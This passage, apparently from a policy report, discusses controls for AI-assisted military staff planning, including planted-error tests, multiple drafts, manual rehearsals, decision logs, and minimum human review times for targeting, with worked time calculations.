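The captains claim that a brigade that adopts AI without these controls is worse off than one without AI, but this is a professional judgement, as they had no such brigade to compare. The Army could test how well the controls work by planting errors in practice drafts and counting how many the section chiefs find. Planted errors would also give officers a reason to keep checking when a tool is nearly always right.

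A staff can reduce the influence of a single draft by asking for several. It might request one that treats the enemy's artillery as the key to the bridge, one that starts from what the enemy commander wants, and one that makes the case for waiting a day. The display could show expected casualties both as soldiers lost and as soldiers unhurt. Reading three versions at ten minutes each takes half an hour. But drafts from one model may all leave out the same fact, as the War College's model left out Taiwan, so a second model or an officer who has not seen the drafts would be a better check.

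AI is probably safest in a planning meeting when it asks questions, because a bad question wastes a minute, while a bad answer in an order can get a platoon shelled by its own side. The captains used AI this way, but did not let it determine the commander's intent, accept risk, authorise fires or sign orders. They based these limits on what command means, not on any regulation, and want brigades to write them into standing procedures before a crisis. A stricter rule, that the commander always dictates the intent, would take perhaps five minutes and remove the temptation to sign an AI-written paragraph because it reads well.

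#### Practising without the tools and keeping records

The captains also advise staffs to assume that connections will fail and to rehearse planning without AI. They write that a staff that can't plan without its tools "has not adopted AI. It has become dependent on it." Rehearsals would show how much longer a staff takes without AI. If a brigade writes an order in 23 hours with AI, it needs 69 hours' notice to leave its subordinates two thirds of the available time. If it takes 40 hours without AI, it needs 120 hours' notice. The commander should know the difference before the enemy jams the network. Regular manual planning would also give lieutenants the practice they need to recognise a bad draft.

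Logs mainly help after the event. A useful log would record the model's version and settings, the age of the data, the options on the screen, how long the officer spent on them and why the officer approved one. Software can record all of this except the reason, which the officer would have to write. One sentence takes less than a minute, though under pressure people may paste the same one every time. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the Lantos commission that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers, so somebody outside the unit would need access to the logs. Joseph Chapa's warning also applies, because even a complete log of a complex model's recommendations may not show why the model made them.

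#### Reserving the time that AI saves

If AI saves a brigade staff five hours, the commander could set aside two for challenging the plan and pass three down to the battalions. Under the one-third rule, platoons receive four ninths of whatever time the brigade passes on, so a two-hour brigade review leaves them with about 53 minutes less. The review is worth that time if it uncovers a minefield, but not if the staff uses it to improve slides, so commanders would have to decide in advance what the review is for.

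A reserve for targeting could set a minimum review time by type of target. The illustrative cell of 20 reviewers has 14,400 person-minutes a day. The commander might require 60 person-minutes for any target in a town and five for an isolated military site. The cell could review 1,000 targets in a day if 100 were in towns and the rest were isolated military sites, since that would take 10,500 person-minutes. If 200 were in towns, the work would take 16,000 person-minutes, and about 27 of the town targets would have to wait until the next day. With no minimum, the reviewers would probably get through all 1,000 by spending less time on each.
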